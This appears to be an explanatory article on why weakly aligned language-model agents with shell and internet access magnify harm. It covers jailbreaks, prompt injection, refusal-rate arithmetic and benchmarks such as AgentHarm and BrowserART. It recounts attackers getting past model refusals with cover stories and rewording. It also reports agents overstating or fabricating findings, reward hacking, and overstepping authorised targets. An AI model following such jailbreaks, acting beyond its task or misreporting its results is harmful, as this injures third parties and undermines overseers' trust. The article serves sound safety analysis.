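# Risks of giving a weakly aligned language model internet access and a shell or Python interpreter

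## What changes when a language model gets a shell and the internet?

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made such programs familiar as chatbots that answer typed questions. On its own, the model can only produce text. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's announcement of the first connections between ChatGPT and outside tools, says that this text may contain useful instructions, "but to actually follow these instructions you need another process." With a chatbot, that process is a person, who may check the answer, ignore it or lack the skill to use it.

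Developers have since replaced the human with software. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests for an ordinary program to do something, such as run a command or fetch a web page. That program, called the harness or scaffold, also gives the model its instructions and returns the results. NIST, the US standards agency, uses much the same definition of an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and adds that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

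The two tools that matter most are a shell and an internet connection. A shell is a text interface for giving commands to a computer's operating system, and an interpreter that runs code in the Python programming language is nearly equivalent. A model with internet access and either of these can do much of what a person can do at a keyboard. If its good behaviour is unreliable, a trick or a lapse that would once have produced bad text can lead to a break-in or a deleted database.

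### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to download a public table of monthly rainfall and draw a chart. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will respond to. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this prompt for Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and what network access it has, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The shell tool's entry is a few lines that give its name, explain that it runs a command and returns the output, and list the fields the model can fill in, such as the command and a time limit.

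The model responds with a tool call to download the file. A tool call is only structured text, so nothing happens until the harness reads it. The harness downloads the file, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then writes a short Python script to read the table and plot it. The script fails because the weather office entered "trace" in a column of numbers, and Python's error message is added to the prompt like any other output. The model rewrites the script to count "trace" as zero, and the harness runs it and saves a chart to the disk. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

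The user never said what to do about "trace", so the model decided. That decision was harmless, but an agent makes many like it, because a single turn (everything from the request to the closing message) can contain hundreds of tool calls. Throughout the turn, the model works from a growing prompt that contains the developer's instructions, the user's words, the downloaded table and the error message, all as text. When a conversation in Codex grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

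Bolin also points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, rather than its closing message. A user who reads only the message gets the model's account of what it did, which may be incomplete or wrong.

### What the interpreter, the shell and the internet each add

An interpreter lets the model run any program it can write. The model can use a program to do a calculation instead of predicting the answer, and it can analyse data sets or convert files the same way. This is fairly safe on a sealed machine. Faulty or malicious code can wreck the machine, but the provider can replace it.

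A shell adds access to whatever is already on the machine, including its files, its installed programs, and any stored credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system). A Python interpreter often gives the same access, since Python code can usually run system commands. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on two proprietary agent products that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025 to find weaknesses before others did. In one product, the team ran system commands through the Python interpreter and found security certificates, references to the addresses of internal services, and data left over from earlier sessions. The agent had no use for most of this, but had access to it because it was in the environment where the agent ran.

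An internet connection lets the model reach systems that belong to other people and exposes it to text written by strangers, any of whom may have written it for an agent to read. Reading a page also sends information out. *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a shell designed for agents, notes that a request to a web server reveals the requested address to whoever controls the server. When OpenAI built its first browsing tool for ChatGPT, it allowed the tool to request pages but not to submit forms, and said this reduced some risks without eliminating them.

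### Why the combination exceeds the sum of its parts

A model with both internet access and an interpreter can run code from the internet, including malicious programs, and send private data from its machine over the internet. A model with only a browser can read a malicious program but not run it, and one with only an interpreter can open a private file but not send it anywhere.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known description of how an agent can leak data. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft. Vendors seem to agree, since they usually fixed the flaws Willison catalogued by blocking the route through which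 data left, which is easier than training a model never to follow an attacker's instructions. An agent with a shell on a computer in everyday use and an open internet connection will tend to meet all three conditions, even if no one chose to combine them.

Even an agent with no private data to steal can use its connection to attack someone else's server, or install software that extends what it can do next. Eykholt and colleagues call agents that execute code "effectively unbounded, self-modifying programs". A tester can list the functions of conventional software, but an agent writes new ones as it runs, partly in response to text that outsiders control. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with built-in policy checks, reports that a bad instruction that would once have altered a chatbot's answer can now trigger file operations, database updates or transfers of data between systems.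 Testing each component separately will miss much of the risk, which *SoK* (Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, attributes to how the model, tools, data and execution environment fit together.

People also have less time to intervene. A person who reads a dangerous answer can stop before acting on it. In *Misalignment monitoring*, its documentation for a service that watches agents for signs of trouble, OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete by the time the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action.

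For these reasons, developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the programs inside it from affecting anything outside. A sandbox's outbound access is the set of connections it is allowed to make to other machines. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex has full internet access while setup scripts run, but access is off by default once the agent starts working. Users can turn it back on, either fully or only for destinations on an allowlist, a list of what is permitted. Allowlists can also restrict which commands an agent may run.

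### The three forms of weak alignment

Here, a model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developer and user intend. A weakly aligned model does this unreliably. Weak alignment is a matter of degree, and does not imply that a model has bad intentions, or any intentions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that used a web browser by mouse and keyboard, grouped the dangers by whether the user, the website or the model might be "misaligned". This division is useful because the culprit and the victim differ in each case.

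**The user jailbreaks the model.** A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The victim is usually a third party. Some jailbreaks take very little effort. When the IBM team asked one agent for code that would open its own host machine to outside control, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it.

**A third party redirects the model.** In an indirect prompt injection, somebody places instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them. The victim is often the user, who has done nothing wrong. The loop itself makes this possible. Harnesses label text by origin, and Codex ranks the developer's messages above the user's, but Willison observes that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens (the units in which a model processes text) and that models cannot reliably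 tell whose instructions count. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and overlook the danger to their own users.

**The model oversteps unprompted.** Without any attacker involved, the model takes an action that the task did not authorise, whether or not anyone had forbidden it. This includes plain mistakes. When OpenAI gave Operator 100 everyday tasks with no safeguards in place, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Of those, 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Other cases look more like excessive zeal, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. A more recent test gave models a difficult or impossible task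 and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports rates of 48% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0% for Astra. Training can evidently reduce this tendency a lot, at least for the kind of overreach that the test covers.

NIST divides the risks slightly differently. It includes models redirected by hostile data and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective, adds models sabotaged during training, and leaves out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. That omission makes sense for an agency asking how to protect agents, but less sense for other internet users, who could be the targets of those attacks.

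### The model and what surrounds it

All three forms are weaknesses of the trained model, but people rarely use a trained model by itself. A provider may add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. The harness may block certain tool calls or pause for the user's approval, and the sandbox may make an action impossible even if the model attempts it.

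In OpenAI's Operator, these layers address different risks. OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on older versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them with no mitigations, in 47% when the developers changed only the model's written instructions, and in 23% with the final version. A manual review found only one truly concerning case among those that remained, and a separate monitor caught it. The simplest and most useful measure against the model's own mistakes was having it ask the user before sending an email or completing a purchase, which cut the risk by about 90%.

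A misbehavior rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers were switched on. The 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model without the production safeguards it would have had when customers used it. This difference matters most in capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do. Testers often run them with some safeguards off because refusals would hide what the model is able to do.

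Each layer of protection also has limited coverage. The sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools that a user adds from elsewhere need their own protection. One of the IBM team's targets had a debugging page where users could run code directly, without going through the model, so alignment training could not prevent misuse of that page.

### From plugins to agents that finish a week's work

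OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, and Willison (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* that day that they made ChatGPT interesting as a general-purpose tool. Among the first were a web browser and Code Interpreter, which ran Python on a machine operated by OpenAI. The company kept the two separate, so code that the model wrote could not reach the internet. Users who tested the interpreter that spring persuaded the model to break the rules it recited about which folders it could read and which commands it could run, and some saw this as careless security. Others, including someone who had worked on the feature, replied that neither the model nor the interpreter was supposed to be a barrier. On this early view, a provider should assume that the user controls the machine running the code, keep nothing valuable on it, and enforce the real limits, such as blocking internet access, from outside.

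Later agents strained that assumption. Codex CLI, released in April 2025, works on the user's own computer, which is full of things worth protecting. The models also became far more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It is a measure of how hard the tasks are, and the agent itself is usually faster. GPT-4, released in the same month as the plugins, reached about four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cited an estimate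 of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was running out of hard tasks. When METR released an update with longer tasks in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that measurement was becoming harder. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the findings that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

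## Why does a jailbreak do more damage when the model can act?

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets only text. If that text is a program for breaking into a company's server, the person still has to find a server it might work on, run the program, work out why it failed, fix it, and recognise what is worth stealing once inside. Some people fail at each of these steps, and the safety of chatbots has always depended partly on that, although no developer planned it.

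A jailbroken agent with a shell and an internet connection does most of this work itself. It runs and repairs the program in the same loop that a harmless agent uses to draw a chart, so its user doesn't need to understand the program. Because an agent is software, one person can also start twenty copies against twenty targets and leave them running, so a jailbreak that is no easier than before can do much more damage.

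Many attackers mainly want code, which they can copy out of a chat and run themselves, pasting any error messages back in. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware and similar tools. A chatbot that couldn't run code would have been enough for some of that.

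Copying commands by hand takes time and attention. AI executed 5,317 commands in a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). At a minute each, a person would have needed almost 90 hours to paste them in, which is tedious but possible over the roughly seven weeks the campaign lasted. An espionage campaign a few months earlier reached several operations per second, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and nobody can paste that fast. The objection is therefore strongest for one patient person with one target, and weaker for someone who has thirty targets or would not know what to do with the code.

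### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula sets the argument out:

expected completed harms = attempts × chance of compliance × chance of completion after compliance

An attempt here is one effort to make a model take part in something harmful. The model may refuse, and even if it complies, the attempt may cause no harm. This table uses invented numbers to show how the formula works.

| | Attempts | Compliance | Completion after compliance | Expected completed harms |
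|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, and a person acts on the text | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 4 |
| Agent, with ten times the attempts | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| Agent, with compliance cut twentyfold | 1,000 | 0.05% | 40% | 0.2 |

Suppose a chatbot complies with 1% of jailbreak attempts, so 1,000 attempts produce ten compliant answers. If people carry out 2% of those, the expected number of completed harms is 0.2. If the same model runs as an agent and finishes 40% of them, the expected number rises to 4, even though the compliance rate hasn't changed. To get back to 0.2, the developer would have to cut compliance from 1% to 0.05%. So a refusal rate that was good enough for a chatbot may be much too low for the same model with a shell. If people also make more attempts because each one takes less effort, the difference in expected harm grows.

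The factor of twenty depends on the user's skill. The increase in completed attempts goes mainly to people who would have failed without the agent. A skilled intruder might complete 30% of attempts using only a chatbot's text, so an agent that completes 40% would raise their success rate by only a third. That person would gain more from running many attempts at once.

The formula also gives every harm equal weight, which is fine for comparing two versions of one crime but not for estimating total damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a fuller version that calculates the expected economic damage per year. It separates three ways AI can add to that damage: more attacks ("volume uplift"), a higher chance that each one succeeds ("efficacy uplift"), and access to larger, more valuable or better defended victims ("target uplift"). Its estimates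 depend on experts' informed guesses about how indicators such as a model's benchmark scores would change each factor.

### Three hundred tries at a 1% chance

A 99% refusal rate protects less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Cutting the chance per try to 0.05% lowers that to about 14%, but 6,000 tries bring it back to 95%. People could always retry with a chatbot, but they had to read each answer and judge whether it was any good. When an agent runs code, the result often shows whether the attempt worked, so a program can do both the retrying and the checking.

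Real jailbreak attempts are not fully independent, so an attacker can't tell from an average success rate of 1% whether repeating a request will help. If every request works one time in a hundred, repetition helps. If one request in a hundred works every time and the rest never work, the attacker has to vary the request instead.

There is evidence that repeating an attack helps it succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They found that repeated sampling can bring out unsafe behaviour after a model has refused, and they describe the training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". They recommend that testers report the cumulative failure over many tries, since a single try can look reassuring.

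Requests also differ greatly in how often they produce unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures, for each request, the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. It then uses a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 10,000 that users might send. One experiment tested for answers with valid information about dangerous tasks. In cases where no tested request worked more than half the time but a later one did, using the worst tested request as the estimate gave an error of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.16 for the forecasting method. A developer who relies on the worst result from a few hundred test requests can therefore badly underestimate what thousands of users will find.

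Nguyen and colleagues' results also show that "compliance" in a chat may mean little. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when answers were scored by keywords, but only 2.7% of the time when a second model judged them by stricter instructions. An attacker could therefore get past a chatbot's refusal and still have nothing usable. An agent at least gets an error message when its code is useless, and can try to repair it.

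### The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

The argument so far rests only on arithmetic and reasoning about steps. Two criminal campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 were early real-world tests of it. Both involved Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs commands on the user's machine.

In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a cybercriminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including some in government, healthcare, the emergency services and religion. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected credentials, moved through the victims' networks and copied their files. The criminal gave it preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but let it choose how to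 get into a network and which data to take.

The agent also read the stolen financial records to judge how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's figures and cited regulations it might have broken. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. With a chatbot, the criminal would have had to read files from 17 organisations, or at least choose which ones to paste in.

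The November report described a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. Its operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and they split the attack into pieces that each looked routine.

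Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In two of the report's examples, the operator spent roughly one minute reviewing for every twenty or thirty minutes the model worked. In the first, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the review took two to ten minutes. In the second, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the review took five to twenty minutes.

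Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They succeeded against a handful of about 30 targets, which suggests that even a well-funded group still completed fairly few of its attacks.

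Many security researchers did not accept the November account. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers and check the story. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for this, and his fellow researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that hope to shape regulation to their own advantage.

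Others doubted that the attack mattered much, even if the account was true. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites researchers who had found that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. They also thought agents automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools.

The complaint about evidence was fair, since only Anthropic had the logs and the figure of 80 to 90% is still the company's own estimate. The point about old tools is also correct, and Anthropic had itself reported that the operators relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source software. But it barely weakens the argument that a jailbreak does more damage when the model can act. More attacks can be completed without any new techniques if the model supplies the skill and persistence to use the old ones. The argument still needed outside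 evidence that agents could do this over many steps.

### What attackers' own records showed in 2026

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered files that the operator had carelessly left on servers they controlled. The files cover 34 sessions, in which the operator wrote 1,088 prompts and AI executed 5,317 commands, about five for each prompt. According to Check Point Research, the breach affected tax, civil registry and vehicle records, patient files and electoral infrastructure. Claude Code carried out the intrusions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the collected data. The operator used that analysis to give Claude new tasks.

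Claude recognised the first requests as an attack, refused them and warned the user about malicious intent, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The operator then found a workaround that carried over to later sessions and did not need repeating. This is worse than the simple formula suggests, because the formula treats each attempt as a fresh chance for the model to refuse, while here one success was enough for the rest of the campaign.

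A second firm, Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, examined part of the same material, more than 350 files from the intrusion into a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line program with 49 modules that Claude wrote and kept revising as parts of it failed. The firm judges that AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. All the techniques it found were already well documented, but the models put them to use very quickly.

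The operator had asked Claude to survey the utility's office network and had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the systems that monitor and control the water infrastructure, identified it as a valuable target, and researched the vendor's documentation. It then tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos saw no further sign that the attacker had reached the control systems and, contrary to what some public warnings suggest, has not observed AI agents disrupting infrastructure on their own. Still, the agent had identified a more dangerous target than its user had thought to look for. A jailbroken chatbot might have explained what such a server does, but the user would have had to find the server first and ask about it.

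OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions that a low-skilled attacker ran on a server they had broken into. The server's owner noticed and copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning up. The files document breaches of at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only vague orders. The agent researched exposed services, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed it had access and collected the data. The attacker also asked the same agent to help edit a résumé that included a full name. Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money.

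Again the attacker claimed to be doing authorised testing. In those sessions, Claude's safeguards blocked nine requests and Codex's blocked one. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data, and rewording the request usually got past them. Ten blocks in over a thousand sessions is a refusal rate of about 1%, whereas the worked example assumed 1% compliance. Once a cover story works, refusals prevent very little, and the damage depends almost entirely on what the agent can finish.

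Stricter refusals would not easily fix this, because thousands of security professionals truthfully say the same things every day. They attack their clients' systems to test them, and the model cannot check who has a contract. The OALABS researchers themselves ran into several blocks while building a tool to read the attacker's logs.

### Open-weight models

The same researchers argue that tighter refusals would also achieve little, because attackers could probably do all of this with less restrictive models, such as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi. Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls it, and some modified versions do not refuse requests. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you’ve got this*, a study of logs and other files that attackers left behind, describes an attacker who switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version that did it without question.

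This weakens the hope that better refusals in hosted models will reduce the total harm. A jailbreak still does more damage when the model can act, since a downloaded model with a shell acts just as a hosted one does. To use invented numbers again, suppose that an open-weight agent always complies and finishes 10% of its tasks, while a hosted agent finishes 40% but complies only 1% of the time. In 100 attempts, the open-weight agent completes 10 tasks and the hosted one completes 0.4, so an attacker would choose the open-weight agent even though it is less capable.

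Hosted models still seem to be worth the trouble for attackers. Check Point Research found that more advanced attackers combine commercial models with open or uncensored ones, which they use where the commercial provider restricts output. Criminals also steal access to commercial models on a large scale, which suggests that free models don't serve them as well. This advantage seems unlikely to last, at least for simple crimes. The models in the OALABS case, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were already at least one generation behind the best available, so an open-weight model does not need to match the current leaders to break into 14 poorly defended companies.

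### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The use of AI tools in attacks has spread. Check Point Research describes a move from experimental use by states to everyday use by criminals, which slightly oversimplifies the change because the extortionist of August 2025 was already a criminal. In February 2026, Claims Journal reported Amazon's finding that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. In August, Claims Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report that Russian-speaking hackers had used Cursor, another coding agent, to help them break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes three unrelated attackers, one of them a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations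 in late June.

The widest survey is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included state-linked spies, criminal gangs and a lone political activist. Several of the cases were very fast:

- One criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
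- Members of the same loose collective collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful approach with small changes for each.
- The activist, who was after European political parties and organisations around them, tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14.

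The speeds are better evidence than the activist's one-in-three figure, since they show how many attempts one person can now make. The figure is not a reliable completion rate, because nobody knows how many of those organisations the activist could have entered without AI, and these cases were among the most notable that Anthropic found rather than typical ones.

Anthropic's explanation fits the formula quite well. None of these operations depended on a technique new to defenders. Agents reduced the labour and skill each attack required while the possible payoff stayed about the same, so more targets became worth attacking. Attempts and completion therefore rose more than the damage per success. Anthropic adds that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also says that autonomy is a poor guide to severity, because a human directed every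 step in several of the most serious breaches.

None of the cyber operations in the survey used Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which have additional safeguards against harmful cyber work. The safeguards may be why, but it is also possible that attackers did not need better models, given what they managed with older ones.

### How much skill an attacker still needs

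Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its study of the 832 banned accounts also found that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk users, but the ability to orchestrate AI does. Cisco Talos came to nearly the opposite view after studying a collection of attackers' files. It found that people's existing skills largely determined what they achieved with AI. Experienced attackers built highly effective platforms, while beginners produced things that technically worked but that they could not improve or maintain.

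In one of the Talos cases, a person with little understanding of programming persuaded a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, apparently for use with nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object as the real purpose became clear, but it had already delivered the basic tool. After that, the attacker had to argue with it over every repair. In another case, an experienced sender of bulk email had an agent build and run a whole mailing platform, often with instructions no longer than "u do it". A security feature of the outgoing mail stayed broken throughout the recorded period, the statistics were often implausible, and the agent spent much of its time fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

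The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different stages of a crime. A beginner with an agent can now complete a break-in, as happened at the 14 companies in the OALABS case. Turning break-ins into a lasting and profitable operation seems to take judgement that the agent does not supply. Skilled attackers gain more than the simple formula implies, because they can attack targets that were previously too difficult. The hypothetical intruder whose completion rate rose from 30% to 40% might gain even more by choosing harder targets.

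### Logs and account bans

Criminals who use a hosted agent, unlike those who run a downloaded model, send every request through the provider's systems, where the provider can detect the abuse and close the account. In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. A ban cuts off access, which lowers the number of attempts in the formula.

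How much a provider's response limits the damage depends on timing. The extortionist of August 2025 may have reached 17 organisations within a month, and the Mexican campaign lasted about seven weeks. Schneier notes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. When a breach takes three hours, a provider that reacts the same day may be too late to protect that victim, although it can still protect the next one. Attackers have also used access stolen from legitimate customers, in the activist's case for a month, so the abuse appeared under those customers' names.

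Check Point Research notes that every operation it documented was discovered through the attacker's mistakes or the provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's defences. The known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers and closely monitored models. An attacker who ran an open-weight agent on private hardware and kept the logs secure would probably not appear in any of these reports.

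## Do models that refuse in chat also refuse when they have tools?

The worked example of expected harm gave the chatbot and the agent the same 1% chance of complying with a jailbreak. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the agent's chance should be higher. Most of the models tested refused harmful requests less often when they had tools, although the difference ranged from about one percentage point to more than sixty. Public results for models from late 2026 provide less direct evidence.

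### The same requests with and without tools

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, found the widest gap between refusals in chat and refusals with tools. They built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, and paired each task with a chat request of nearly the same meaning. In one pair, the chatbot is asked to write an email that persuades somebody to reveal their social security number, and the agent is asked to write it to a particular address. Other tasks involve more clicking than writing, such as guessing the password to a stranger's account. The agents worked mostly on imitation websites, and the researchers monitored any use of the real internet.

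The team tested eight models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged most of the results, and for ten tasks a program counted clicks or login attempts. With no jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Agents that used Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%, so a large gap is not inevitable. The main weakness is the measure, which covers whether an agent tried to do harm but not whether it succeeded. The team's own checks also found that the judge missed some harmful attempts and reported others that had not happened.

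*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly, et al., 2024) found a smaller gap. Its 110 tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and each requires two to eight different tools. In one, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. The tools are simulated and return prepared answers, which makes the tasks safe to run but easier than the crimes they imitate. The researchers tested 15 models. To compare agent tasks with chat, they rewrote some of the tasks so that a written answer would be enough, and tried both versions on four models. All four refused the agent versions less often, by 7 to 23 percentage points.

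*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked nine models for malicious programs, first directly and then in a loop where the model could compile and revise its code. Each of the 160 prompts named a function and described what it should do. All nine models refused less often in the loop. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell only from 19.4% to 18.1%, while that of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 23.1% to zero. These results are hard to interpret because the model in the loop could see a judge's score for each answer, and refusals scored zero. Some models may have refused less because of the score rather than the tools.

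*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with and without OpenHands, the open-source harness that Kumar and colleagues had used. On openly malicious requests, the agents produced harmful code 1.6 times as often on average as the models did alone. GPT-4.1 was the only exception, and its harmful output fell from 34.1% to 15.0%. As an agent, it still went along with about 35% of the requests, but it often stopped to ask a question that nobody was there to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the results, and its judgments closely matched those of people who checked 100 of them.

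Three of the four experiments included GPT-4o. With tools, its compliance rate was 62 percentage points higher in BrowserART, 23 points higher in AgentHarm and 1 point higher in RedCode. The rate had little room to rise in RedCode, because GPT-4o refused less than a fifth of the requests even without tools. The gap between a model's refusal rates in chat and as an agent therefore varies with the tasks, the harness and how often the model refuses in chat. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current models.

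### What a jailbreak adds

Jailbreaks written for chatbots also worked on agents. When Kumar and colleagues manually reworded requests that the agents had refused, the share of tasks that GPT-4o attempted rose from 74% to 98%. The share rose from 13% to 63% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and from 11% to 40% for Claude 3 Opus.

These figures do not show that agents are easier to jailbreak than chatbots, because showing that would require trying the same jailbreak on both. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with a fixed template, a block of text that an attacker can wrap around any request. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

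| Model | Chat, no jailbreak | Agent, no jailbreak | Chat, template | Agent, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% | 72.7% | 29.5% |

For three of the four models, the template widened the gap between chat and agent refusals or left it about the same. Claude 3 Haiku instead refused more agent tasks with the template than without it. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the agents' weakness because the team had adapted the template's wording to tool calls.

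A jailbroken agent might still be too confused to do much harm, because some jailbreaks make chatbots noticeably less capable. AgentHarm tests for this with a harm score, which gives partial credit for each correct step, such as emailing the right address. Fixed rules decide most of the score, and a model judges only narrow points such as whether an email is on topic. The template removed most of the refusals and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7% and GPT-4o's from 48.4% to 72.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as its score on harmless versions of the tasks (82.0%), so the template did not make it noticeably less capable.

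Even without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of requests, whereas Llama 3.1 405B refused about nine in ten with or without the jailbreak template. In another part of RedCode, agents were given risky code to run, and adding a sentence that urged them to run it made some of them refuse more often.

Changing the vocabulary worked better. Saha and colleagues found that the average share of harmful results rose from 44.8% when requests named an attack to 70.7% when they described the same program without alarming words.

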